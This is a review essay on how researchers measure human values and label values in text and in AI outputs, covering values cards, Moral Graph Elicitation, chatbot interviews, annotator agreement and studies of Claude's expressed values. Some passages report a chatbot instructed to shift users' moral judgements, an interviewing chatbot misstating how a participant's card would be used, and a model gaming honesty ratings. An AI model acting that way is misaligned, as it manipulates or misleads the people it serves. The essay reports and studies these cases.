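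These items are clearer, but they still don't identify a motive. Karim may badly want his colleagues' confidence because he is afraid they will exclude him. The new version also has only 20 items for 19 narrow values, so researchers can't check most of those values separately. Its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones, which interrupts a series that began in 2002.

With anchoring vignettes, respondents rate fictional people on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Researchers normally use the vignettes to correct for differences in how people use the scale. If one group rates the same fictional person higher than another group does, researchers adjust the first group's self-ratings downwards. This correction assumes that everyone is judging the same quality.

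Suppose both groups read about Nadia, who would do anything for her friends (F = 7) but often defies her group (G = 2). Group A rates her loyalty at 6.0 and group B at 3.0. If people in both groups have F = 6 and G = 3, those in A rate themselves 0.6 below Nadia and those in B rate themselves 0.6 above her. The usual correction, which compares self-ratings with ratings of Nadia, would then make B falsely look more loyal than A, whereas the uncorrected ratings falsely make A look more loyal.

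Vignettes are more useful for detecting the ambiguity. If the groups also read about Paul, who neglects his friends (F = 2) and defers to his group (G = 7), A would rate him 3.0 and B would rate him 6.0. The groups would rank Nadia and Paul in opposite orders, and a difference in how they use the scale could not explain that. If the descriptions conveyed F and G accurately, the researcher could also work out the weights. But this would not reveal the respondents' own motives. With A's weights, a rating of 5.4 could come from F = 6 and G = 3, or from F = 5 and G = 7.

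Researchers can also ask people how they understood a question. Before using the new European scale in a German survey, Sommer and colleagues tested it by interviewing 21 people in Arabic, German and Russian. Most understood the items as intended, but some Ukrainian refugees asked whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or as they were now. Some participants were also unsure which state a portrait meant when it mentioned a strong state. The researchers added the word "now" to the introduction, and translators received a note defining "the state" as the country where the respondent lives.

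An invariance test might have shown that these items worked differently for refugees, but it would not have explained why. Twenty-one interviews can't show how common a misunderstanding is. To measure that, researchers could ask everyone who rates loyalty in a survey whom they had in mind, and compare those who thought of a friend with those who thought of a group.

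## Can interviews find out what a value word leaves unsaid?

A survey with better questions can separate the meanings researchers already expect. An interviewer can also ask about unexpected meanings, and a chatbot can now do this with hundreds of people at once.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose using such interviews to decide how AI systems should behave. They argue that one-word values are too vague to guide a choice. If a Christian girl asks a chatbot whether to have an abortion, for example, its developers' instruction to respect "freedom" doesn't settle how it should answer. The people they interviewed gave more specific criteria, such as whether the chatbot could help the girl find actions that affirm her autonomy, and whether it could help her find people with more life experience who could give her perspective.

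### Values as criteria for choosing

Following Taylor's account of strong evaluation, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In their example, someone choosing a restaurant where she can reconnect with a friend wants a place that is open and that is intimate enough for the conversation she hopes to have. Both criteria affect her choice, but only intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what she cherishes about the friendship.

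"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" uses the term "attentional policies" for the things a person pays attention to when choosing. It defines a value as a set of these policies that people often use together in one kind of situation and consider part of living well. A values card records the set under a title and a one-line summary.

Three of their cards show how widely the meaning of "honesty" can vary. Suppose Karim, Ruth and Joan each hold one of them, and a friend asks whether the café she wants to open will succeed. The replies are invented.

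| Card | What the person attends to | Reply to the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility (Karim) | doubts about the evidence, the limits of his understanding, the line between fact and speculation | He hasn't seen any figures for that street, so he can only guess. |
| Honest Exchange (Ruth) | precise wording, details, openings for the other person to speak | The rent worries her, and she asks how the friend worked it out. |
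| Embodied Authenticity (Joan) | whether her words feel true in her body, chances to speak from the heart when it is risky | She has a bad feeling about it, and says so. |

All three could rate honesty 6 out of 7. The cards add useful information. For example, Karim would probably change his answer if he saw the accounts, but Joan might not.

A card still records a criterion, not a motive. If Karim qualified his claims only to avoid embarrassment, his fear would go unrecorded whether or not he told the interviewer about it. If he did, his caution would be merely instrumental and would not belong on a card. If he didn't, the card would describe him as humble.

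### From a conversation to a graph

The full procedure, Moral Graph Elicitation, begins with a question a user might ask. In the trial, participants chose between the girl's question about abortion, a parent's question about a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, and a question about the weapons rioters used on January 6th. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked them what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

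Participants often begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks what good thing the rule protects, when they last made a similar choice, or what someone they admire would focus on. Once it has enough material, it drafts a card, and the participant can ask for changes.

A program then looks for existing cards that express the same value. Two cards can be merged only if someone following one would attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other.

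Next, participants judge which values are wiser. One value is wiser than another in a given context if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other. The wiser value may clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it with something else. GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether the person became wiser. In one story, someone who wanted to instil discipline realises that the point was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to reach it. If most participants agree, the graph gains an arrow from discipline to curiosity.

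To find the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. Suppose participants also judge a third value, patience, to be wiser than curiosity. Curiosity and patience then have one arrow each, so counting arrows produces a tie. PageRank also considers how well the value at the start of each arrow has done. In a simple version, every value starts with 1 point and passes on 85% of its total:

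discipline = 1

curiosity = 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85

patience = 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57

Patience ranks highest, although nobody compared it with discipline. This ranking assumes that if patience is wiser than curiosity and curiosity is wiser than discipline, patience is also wiser than discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more research.

### What 500 Americans thought of the result

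The trial's 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. After merging, there were 85 values and 100 arrows, and the judgements formed only one small loop.

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. People whose first message sounded ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. Two comparison groups of 300 used an existing method, in which people vote on one another's short statements about how AI should behave, and gave lower ratings on every relevant question.

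The other headline figure is that 89% thought the result fair, but the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value beside two neighbouring ones, and 89% agreed that its position was fair. In an appendix, 89% of those whose value lost endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The first is the safer reading, and it is a different claim from the second because a person can accept a defeat as fair without changing their mind.

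Klingefjord and colleagues also suggest that the graph can be used to find expertise without anyone choosing the experts. They identified 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. As more votes came in, the most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is weak evidence for the method because it covers one value on one question. The same conversations produced 20 different values, which suggests that a single label for this group would have hidden a lot of variation.

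People may accept an appealing description that would suit almost anyone, so feeling well represented by a card does not show that the card is accurate. Participants were also as likely to approve of cards written for a different question (38.3%) as of cards written for their own (38.2%). The researchers conclude that the cards apply to new situations, but the cards may also be so agreeable that people approve of them almost regardless of the question. Giving some participants a stranger's card and asking how well it represented them would help to distinguish these explanations.

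The figures also don't show that a card predicts what anyone does. The cards in the trial describe how ChatGPT should behave, and the researchers accept that the best values for a chatbot may differ from those for a person. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a more demanding check, in which participants played a role-playing game and a language model used the record of their play to predict how they would answer ten yes-or-no questions about privacy a few days later. This check can show that a prediction is wrong, although it still tests answers rather than behaviour.

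### Whose words are on the card?

A published transcript shows how much the chatbot can contribute. The participant first wrote that abortion is murder. When the chatbot questioned her, she recalled a time when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she now thinks about how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance.

The chatbot drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", which included "feelings of loyalty and blessing". She had used neither word, and the card left out her concern for other people's feelings. She approved it on the condition that it applied only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only its conversations with her, although the trial was meant to combine values from the whole group. She refused again, then agreed "but only with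 fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no card with her condition on it.

A researcher who found "loyalty" on this card would learn more about GPT-4's vocabulary than about the participant's, though one conversation can't show how often this happened.

A chatbot might also change the values it is supposed to record, as Martin's daughter may have done when she told him that he loved Frank. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment with 53 people, 47 of whom also took part in a follow-up. The chatbot had instructions to make people's moral judgements more lenient if they began above the midpoint of the scale, and stricter if they began below it. Participants also talked to a neutral chatbot, and this comparison matters because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle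 anyway when people repeat them. A chatbot interviewer has no instructions to persuade, so its effect may be much smaller. But 15 minutes of questions about what matters to someone could still have some effect, and participants in the 2024 trial said they had a clearer idea of what was important to them afterwards.

The stories about wisdom carry a greater risk of persuasion, because GPT-4 writes each one to make the change of values look like progress. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using participants' own stories in future. Researchers could also test for it by showing half the participants a story in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline. If most of them also thought this person had become wiser, the arrows would mainly reflect the storytelling. The number of votes is also modest, since 500 people judging three stories each could cast at most 1,500,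 an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows.

### When values conflict

One could object that people disagree about abortion because their values conflict, and that no interview can change that. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that many conflicts disappear once people look behind their slogans or notice that their values apply in different contexts. A value that balances both sides may resolve other conflicts. For example, Ruth would tell her friend about the husband's affair and her sister would stay out of it, but both might accept that it is wiser to find out first what the friend would want to know.

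If no such value turns up, the procedure leaves the conflict out of the graph, which happened about 4% of the time. This is a reasonable way to avoid inventing agreement, but it also makes the graph show less disagreement than there was among the participants. The researchers accept that some disputes are really about power, and that developers would have to settle these by voting or building separate models. They also don't know how well the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China.

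They also claim that cards come closer than goals or preferences to what people care about, so a model trained on cards is less likely to pursue a poor substitute. The format alone offers limited protection, because a model trained hard enough to score well on "Honest Exchange" could learn to say whatever its raters find honest.

All three researchers later wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) with a much larger group. The paper proposes aligning institutions as well as AI systems with "thick models of value". A values card shows how a record of a value can be thicker than a word, because it includes what the person attends to. The graph adds the context and the values that others consider wiser. Williams meant something different when he called concepts thick. The quality of the added detail depends on the quality of the interview.

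### Inferring values from a month of chat

Researchers can avoid leading questions by not asking about values. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that behaved like a curious friend. Its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages about work, games, family and dinner. A language model then used the conversations to predict each person's answers to Schwartz's 57-item portrait questionnaire, and explained its predictions.

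The predictions matched people's own answers exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two people answering at random on a six-point scale would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. Agreement also varied greatly between values. After correcting for chance, it was 0.48 for humility but only 0.01 for independence of thought, even though three quarters of the predictions for independence of thought were within one point. A model can come close on a popular value by predicting a high rating for everybody.

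The explanations show where the inferences went wrong. The model inferred that one man didn't care much about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. It scored another man 2 out of 6 for valuing his country's security because the subject had never come up. He had given himself a 5, but after reading the explanation he decided the model's score was right. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up his own opinion because the explanation was fluent. Yun and colleagues regard the case as a clear example of trusting a machine too readily.

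A third participant told Day that she lived as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model gave her 6 out of 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, but she had given herself a 3 because she didn't much care what others thought of her. In casual conversation she had expressed a feeling that a values card might have excluded, and the model treated that feeling as a value. If Karim's fear of exclusion came up over a month of messages, the model could similarly record it as a concern for harmony.

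By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed AI can understand human values. Yet in a blind comparison, 15 preferred the chart based on their own survey answers to the one based on the model's predictions. Some who preferred the model's chart had reasons to doubt their own answers. One had misread several questions, and another thought Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of the scale.

### A shared list of 396 values

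Letting people talk freely makes their values hard to compare. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave people a common vocabulary instead. Their dataset, Re3Culture, contains 6,402 answers to everyday dilemmas, and 924 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore took part in the project. For each dilemma, participants saw a list of value phrases, usually no more than 12. They chose the relevant ones, added any that were missing, ranked them, and wrote an answer. They did this once for what their community expects and once for themselves.

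The phrases come from a codebook of 396 values, which the researchers built from statements by language models rather than participants' own words. The models, often playing members of particular cultures, produced 544,447 short statements of value. A program grouped statements with similar meanings, and a model named each group. The codebook divides honesty more finely than most surveys do. Its 50 most frequent entries include "being honest and transparent", "being honest while staying tactful", "being honest to build trust" and "being genuine rather than performing". "Being honest to build trust" includes a purpose, so Klingefjord and colleagues might exclude it as merely instrumental.

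A shared list of values lets researchers count disagreements. If Ruth ranks "communicating openly and honestly" above "respecting people's privacy and boundaries" and her sister does the reverse, a researcher can see how many people in Japan side with each of them. Rankings can also reveal different concerns behind the same answer. One participant in Singapore and another in China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, but the first was concerned about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order.

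The rankings also support the claim that people's general ratings of values do little to predict their particular choices. Yao and colleagues used each person's answers to a Schwartz questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a dilemma. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model first had to assign the phrases to Schwartz's categories, and any errors it made would have lowered the figure.

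The codebook has its own ambiguities. For 47% of the models' statements, the group the program chose was only slightly closer in meaning than the next best one. A more serious concern is that the phrases came from language models playing roles. When Yao and colleagues compared real participants with models playing members of the same cultures, the models showed less variety and resembled some groups, such as younger adults, more than others. The codebook's phrases may miss the same people. Participants could add their own phrases, but busy people may settle for one already on the screen.

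Quality control may also have made people's answers look more orderly than their thinking was. A language model rated 95% of the written answers as fitting the participants' chosen values. Swapping the top two values reduced this to 85%, which suggests the order carried some information. But reviewers had already returned answers that did not reflect the chosen ranking, so the 95% partly measures how well participants followed instructions.

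Merging cards involves the same trade-off between free expression and comparability. In the 2024 trial, about 485 people produced 85 values, or fewer than six people per value on average. A stricter test for merging would preserve more of what each person said, but might leave many cards that belong to only one person. A looser test would make larger groups, but could put Karim, Ruth and Joan back together under "honesty".

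Researchers could reduce the loss by asking people to explain their reasons before choosing from a list. Ruth would first explain in her own words why she would tell her friend about the affair, then choose the closest phrase from the list and say what it left out. If she chose "communicating openly and honestly", she might add that she would keep quiet about a stranger's husband. The interviewer would then know that her honesty here depends on the friendship, and could ask what would make her stop caring whether her friend knew.

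## How reliably can people and language models name the value in a text?

Several of the studies above used a language model to decide which value a sentence expresses. Yao and colleagues, for example, used one to sort their 396 phrases into Schwartz's categories. A person or model doing this task reads a text and picks the values it expresses from a fixed list. In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trace the method to a 2022 collection of arguments labelled with values and a public competition that followed it.

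Which value a text expresses is often debatable. For *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026), 66 experts labelled news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. One sentence defended a decision to let states drop engine maintenance from the test for bus drivers, on the grounds that testing only what matters for safety would bring in more qualified drivers to take children to school. One expert labelled the sentence societal security. Another marked only the second half and labelled it universalism, in the narrower sense of concern for everyone's welfare.

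Both labels are reasonable, since the sentence is about preventing accidents and making sure children can get to school. Neither label identifies the speaker's motive, which might have been to stop parents complaining about cancelled buses.

### A thousand Russian texts

In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten value types. They began with 70,649 texts, mostly messages that were inappropriate or about sensitive topics. A language model specialised in values labelled these texts, and a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, labelled 43,165 of them again. The two models chose the same value for 14,516 of those, about a third. The researchers took the highest-scoring of these texts for each value, limited how many came from any one source, and used the label both models had chosen as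 the reference label.

Twelve people then labelled the texts, with two working independently on each. They had a guide with definitions and examples, and had to choose exactly one value for each text. At least one of the two chose the reference label for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%. The two agreed with each other on 62.4%.

Some of that agreement would occur by luck. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

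kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means that people agree no more than chance would predict, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agree. Two people choosing at random among ten values would agree about 10% of the time, so an observed agreement of 62.4% gives a kappa of (0.624 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or 0.58.

The 95.0% figure is less impressive than it looks because each text had two chances to match the reference label. A single annotator chose that label 78.1% of the time. If two annotators each had that success rate and their errors were independent, at least one of them would choose it about 95% of the time.

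People are also more likely to accept a label that someone else has proposed than to choose the same label themselves. For *Labels have Human Values* (2026), ten psychologists checked 3,000 labels assigned by a language model and accepted 95% of them. An expert who would have chosen security for the school buses might well have accepted universalism if a model had suggested it.

### Agreement on other texts

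Chetvergov and colleagues used only texts on which two models agreed, which probably made the task easier. Two other studies used less selected material. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) asked experts to label posts from the social network VKontakte. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) asked six experts to name the main values in each of 12 two-hour interviews with people in China. The agreement figures below are kappas or Krippendorff's alphas, a related measure on which 0 and 1 mean the same as they do for kappa.

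| Study | Texts | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chetvergov and colleagues | selected Russian texts | choose one value | 0.58 |
| Scharfbillig and colleagues | news and manifestos | choose the main value, or several if clearly present | 0.55 |
| Milkova and Rudnev | VKontakte posts | mark every value expressed | 0.49 (average per value) |
| Kostina and colleagues | long interviews | name the top three values | 0.39 |
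| Milkova and Rudnev | other VKontakte posts | say whether the post expresses one given value | 0.30 (average per value) |

The figures are only roughly comparable. The 0.55 covers only passages that both experts had marked, so it leaves out disagreements about whether a passage expresses a value at all. The figure also varied between groups, from 0.37 in the German group to 0.70 in the Greek one. The interviews gave experts far more context than a single sentence would, but two hours of talk about someone's hopes and worries also contains more values to choose from.

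### Which values the models confused

Chetvergov and colleagues gave the 1,000 texts to 21 language models and analysed the 20 that gave usable answers. Each model ranked three values for each text. On average, its first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and one of its three choices did 89.2% of the time. About half of the wrong first choices were neighbours of the reference label on the value circle, twice as many as expected from the models' general preferences for certain labels.

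Some mistakes went mostly in one direction. The table gives the share of texts with each reference label that received a particular wrong label.

| Reference label | Wrong label | Share | Reverse mistake | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | fairness to everyone becomes kindness to particular people |
| Stimulation | hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% | excitement becomes pleasure |
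| Conformity | security | 16.5% | 1.9% | following a rule becomes avoiding danger |
| Tradition | conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | keeping a custom becomes obedience |

Mistakes in one direction matter most when researchers add up labels, because they don't cancel out. Using these models to describe a population would overstate openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understate conservation by 3.0 points. The models also differ widely. One labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while the best, Gemma-4-26B, made comparatively few of these mistakes.

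Gemma matched the reference labels 85.9% of the time, more often than the human annotators did. But language models chose those labels, so Gemma may match them because it labels texts in a similar way. The models also received only the names of the values, while the annotators had definitions too, so the models might make fewer mistakes if given definitions. The models the researchers single out are fairly small, and larger ones may also do better.

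### Correcting labels with the value circle

If many mistakes involve neighbouring values, the circle might help to correct them. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tried this with a program trained on the sentences from *ValuesML*. The program estimates how probable it is that a sentence expresses each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values. Normally it assigns every value whose probability passes a threshold. Yeste and Rosso instead calculate a score for each possible set of labels and choose the set with the highest:

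score = evidence for each label + bonus for neighbours − penalty for opposites.

The evidence for a label is positive if its probability is above the threshold and negative if it is below. Suppose the evidence is 0.44 for dominance (a form of power), 0.09 for dependability (a form of benevolence) and −0.05 for control of resources (another form of power). The penalty for an opposing pair is 0.2, and the bonus for the two forms of power, which are neighbours, is 0.1.

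| Labels | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Dominance and dependability | 0.44 + 0.09 − 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Dominance and resources | 0.44 − 0.05 + 0.10 | 0.49 |

The ordinary method would assign dominance and dependability, the two labels with positive evidence. The corrected method would drop dependability and add the resources label. In a real case, experts labelled a sentence about political negotiations over women's retirement age as dominance only. The program also assigned dependability and concern for everyone's welfare, and the correction removed both.

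The correction changed the labels of only 2.45% of sentences and barely changed the program's accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, rose from 0.2934 to 0.2943. Yeste and Rosso had chosen the settings to keep accuracy about the same. The program's mistakes did fit the circle better, with the measure of this fit falling from 0.563 to 0.548 (lower is better). Almost all of this gain came from one part of the measure, the tendency to confuse nearby values more often than distant ones. The share of wrong labels that lay opposite every correct value barely changed, from 50.9% to 50.7%.

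When the researchers put the values in a random order, the correction had almost no effect on this measure. They conclude that Schwartz's order matters, but the measure is based on that order, which gives an advantage to any correction that favours it. The method therefore does more to fit the labels to Schwartz's theory than to improve their accuracy. That is acceptable if a researcher wants labels consistent with the theory, but the corrected labels would be poor evidence that the theory is true.

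People sometimes express distant values together. In the *ValuesML* data, sentences about hedonism were 2.41 times as likely as expected to express tradition too, apparently because people enjoy festivals and national celebrations. The two values are seven steps apart on a circle where the maximum is nine. Yeste and Rosso penalise only pairs at least eight steps apart, so a slightly stricter rule would have penalised this one. They acknowledge that a badly chosen circle could suppress real conflicts between values.

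### Careless labelling or mixed motives?

Readers may disagree because somebody was careless, because the labels were unclear, or because the text expresses several motives. Researchers should improve the labelling if the cause is carelessness or unclear labels, but forcing everyone to agree on a text with several motives would lose information.

In the Russian data, the annotators' departures from the reference label were probably spread across the texts rather than concentrated in a small group of unusually ambiguous ones, though the selection process may have removed such texts. Both annotators matched the reference label on 61.1% of texts, almost exactly what one would expect if all the texts were equally difficult (0.781² = 0.61). If most texts had been clear and a minority mixed, that figure should have been higher. For example, if each annotator had matched the label 95% of the time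 on two thirds of the texts and 44% of the time on the rest, the average would still be 78%, but both would have matched it on about 67% of texts. The disagreement could therefore come from occasional slips on any text, or from a second reading that nearly every text allows.

The models' mistakes don't seem to come mainly from disputed texts either. The models' average rose only from 68.3% to 70.6% when limited to the 611 texts where both people had chosen the reference label.

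Elsewhere, raters disagree too systematically for carelessness to be the only explanation. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly posts on X expressed each of the 19 values. They trained the raters first and excluded those who failed a test, but two people's ratings of the same post still had an average correlation of 0.20. (This measure exaggerates disagreement when a post expresses few values.) Everyone saw concern for others in a post pointing out that not all disabilities are visible, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. For eight of the values, how strongly raters held the value themselves helped predict whether they would find it in a post. Random mistakes would not produce this pattern, but unclear labels could, if people who care about achievement also have a broader idea of what counts as achievement.

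Readers also fill in motives that a text leaves out. When people on VKontakte wrote that they wanted to be healthy, Milkova and Rudnev's experts chose conservation values because they assumed the writers feared illness. GPT-4 tended to choose openness to change, perhaps because it associated health with self-improvement. A short post may not contain enough information to show which motive the writer had. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which examined labels for the morals of stories, found that agreement was highest when the moral stated a value explicitly.

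A more direct test would ask people to reconsider their labels. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators explained each label they gave, and at least a month later they judged all the explanations without being told who had written them. They still accepted 88.6% of their own. Agreement on the labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed those that the annotators who gave them now rejected. Mistakes therefore explained some of the disagreement, but much of it remained.

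This test could have several results for the school bus sentence. If the expert who chose universalism later rejected that label, it was probably a slip. If both experts accepted both explanations, the sentence probably expresses both values. If each accepted only their own explanation, they may understand the labels differently, and clearer definitions might help. Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, report that revising a model's instructions based on its errors brought its labels closer to those of experts.

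But a rule can increase agreement without improving the labels. Counting every mention of children's safety as security, for example, would make the two experts agree without telling anyone more about the sentence. The rule that learning counts as stimulation only when excitement is the goal is more useful, because readers have to consider the reason for learning.

### One label or several?

Requiring readers to choose a single label can make them disagree even when they understand a text in the same way. Suppose two readers both think the school-bus sentence expresses security and universalism equally. If they can choose only one value and each picks at random, they will disagree half the time, although they would agree if they could choose both.

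Milkova and Rudnev's results fit this explanation. Agreement was higher when experts could mark every value in a post than when they judged one value at a time. An expert who considers only one value may find it hard to decide how much of it a post must contain to count, whereas seeing the alternatives makes it easier to notice that another value fits better. Average agreement rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The researchers report 0.60 for the second task, but that figure pools all the values instead of averaging across them. Different experts also labelled different posts in the two tasks, so the format may not explain the whole increase.

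When readers can give a text several labels, they may add every value that seems remotely relevant. Scharfbillig and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling experts to look for a dominant value in ambiguous cases. As a result, only about 6% of the sentences in their data have more than one label, a figure that may understate how often political texts combine values.

Researchers can also record degrees of certainty. Milkova and Rudnev ran GPT-4 five times on each post and scored a value 1 if at least four runs found it, 0.6 if three did and 0 otherwise. This preserves some of the uncertainty, but a 0.6 could mean that the post expresses the value weakly or that it has two different readings. Repeated runs of one model are also a poor substitute for several people, because the model agrees with itself more than people agree with one another. On posts judged for one value at a time, GPT-4's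 agreement with itself averaged 0.65, more than twice the agreement among the experts.

For many purposes the best record would be each reader's full set of labels, with the main one marked and a short reason for each. Researchers could calculate a single label from this and also see whether readers had noticed the same values but ranked them differently. Epstein and colleagues go further and use a person's answers to 25 test questions to predict how that person would label a post. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with people's own ratings, higher than the 0.20 between two people's ratings.

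All these methods describe what a text expresses to its readers. Every reader of Karim's warm messages about his colleagues could choose the label "benevolence" and still miss his fear. Researchers face the same difficulty when they label the values in an AI system's conduct.

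## Do value labels describe what drives an AI system?

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether to tell her friend about an affair. It advises her to tell the truth gently, and a researcher labels the advice "honesty". The label could support three claims. The weakest is that readers see honesty in the advice. A stronger claim is that the chatbot favours honesty across many situations, even when users word the question differently or would rather hear a lie. The strongest is that some state inside the system produces this pattern, as a motive does in a person. A researcher could label many responses accurately and establish the first claim without establishing the third.

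### Labels for 300,000 conversations

The largest attempt to label an AI system's values in ordinary use is *Values in the Wild*, a study from the AI company Anthropic by Huang, Durmus and colleagues. It started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in February 2025. One Claude model picked out the 308,210 in which the response depended more on judgement than on facts. Another read each of these and listed the values in Claude's messages, describing each value in one to four words. A value could be any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to influence the response. For example, if a user complained that a job didn't match its description and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

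The result was 3,307 different labels, with an average of four per conversation. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, followed by "transparency", "clarity" and "thoroughness". Three quarters of the labels each appeared less than 0.04% of the time.

A program grouped labels with similar meanings, and a language model named the groups. Repeating this produced 266 groups, then 26, then five. The researchers rewrote any names they found unclear. The five broadest groups are practical values (31.4% of all mentions), epistemic values, which concern knowledge (22.2%), social values (21.4%), protective values (13.9%) and personal values (11.1%).

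Many labels depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of technology and ethics. Claude's responses also varied with the values users expressed. Claude expressed the same value as the user about 20% of the time when it supported the user's values, but only 1.2% of the time when it strongly resisted them.

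This dependence on context makes it hard to compare models. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of conversations, compared with 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But people used Opus for different things, and the difference disappears within similar tasks. In creative writing, Opus strongly resisted users in 7.9% of conversations, compared with 9.4% in the main sample, which was mostly 3.5 Sonnet, and 10.5% for 3.7 Sonnet. It also resisted slightly less often in software development. Opus still gave strong support more often than the other models in creative writing.

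### What naming and merging leave out

Huang and colleagues also labelled the values that users stated explicitly, and the most common was "authenticity". Users mentioned it most often when they wanted help with marketing material, fiction or career advancement. Someone who wants an advertisement to sound authentic probably has a different concern from someone who is tired of hiding her feelings from her family. Treating both as one value because they share a name would be a jingle fallacy.

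The lower levels of the grouping keep some distinctions, such as those between patient autonomy, learner autonomy, team autonomy and personal autonomy. At the top level, all 3,307 labels fall into five groups because the researchers asked the program for five. Five groups are convenient for a summary, but they aren't evidence that Claude has five kinds of value.

Labels also don't show whose value a response expresses. If Claude writes a prayer for a user, the labelling model may record "religious devotion", and Huang and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether this value belongs to Claude. Other labels describe little more than competence. When a user asked for shorter product titles for a shop selling artificial goods, the labels were helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, some of which might also describe a good spelling checker.

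Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations and approved the values found in Claude's messages 98.8% of the time. The reviewers first thought of values themselves, then judged whether the model's list covered them. The researchers did not test whether the reviewers agreed with one another, and they acknowledge that a Claude model may be inclined to find helpfulness in Claude's own messages.

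### A value system built from models' own text

Instead of grouping labels by meaning, researchers can group values that rise and fall together across models. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, adapted the lexical approach, using text by language models instead of a dictionary. Their version has five steps:

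1. A language model breaks up text that other models have written into short statements of what the text favours, such as a preference for a creative job over a highly structured one.
2. A second model names the values behind each statement and counts how often each value appears. A statement about handing found money to a police officer might yield "honesty" and "altruism".
3. A program removes near-duplicates and keeps the more common term.
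4. The researchers take 33 language models and give each one 21 different instructions about which values to emphasise. This creates 693 test subjects, and another model scores how far each subject's answers support or oppose each value.
5. A technique similar to factor analysis groups values whose scores go together.

The table shows the five resulting factors.

| Factor | Some of its values | Internal consistency |
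|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | confidence, impact, achievement | 0.76 |
| Rationality | objectivity, logic, neutrality | 0.72 |

Risk-taking and rule-following were negatively correlated (−0.55). The researchers had removed some values to make the factors clearer and more reliable, so the consistency figures partly reflect that selection.

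The fourth step raises a more serious problem. If all 33 models receive one instruction to emphasise excitement and another to emphasise order, their scores for "adventure" and "order" will move in opposite directions. This could happen even if none of the models favoured either value without instructions. The factors may therefore partly reflect how models follow instructions about values.

Ye and colleagues compared their value system with Schwartz's ten values and his four broad groups of values. They checked how well each system fitted the value scores and how well it predicted which of two models was safer.

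| Test | Five factors | Ten values | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit (1 is perfect) | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Error in fit (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Correct safety predictions | 87% | 74% | 81% |

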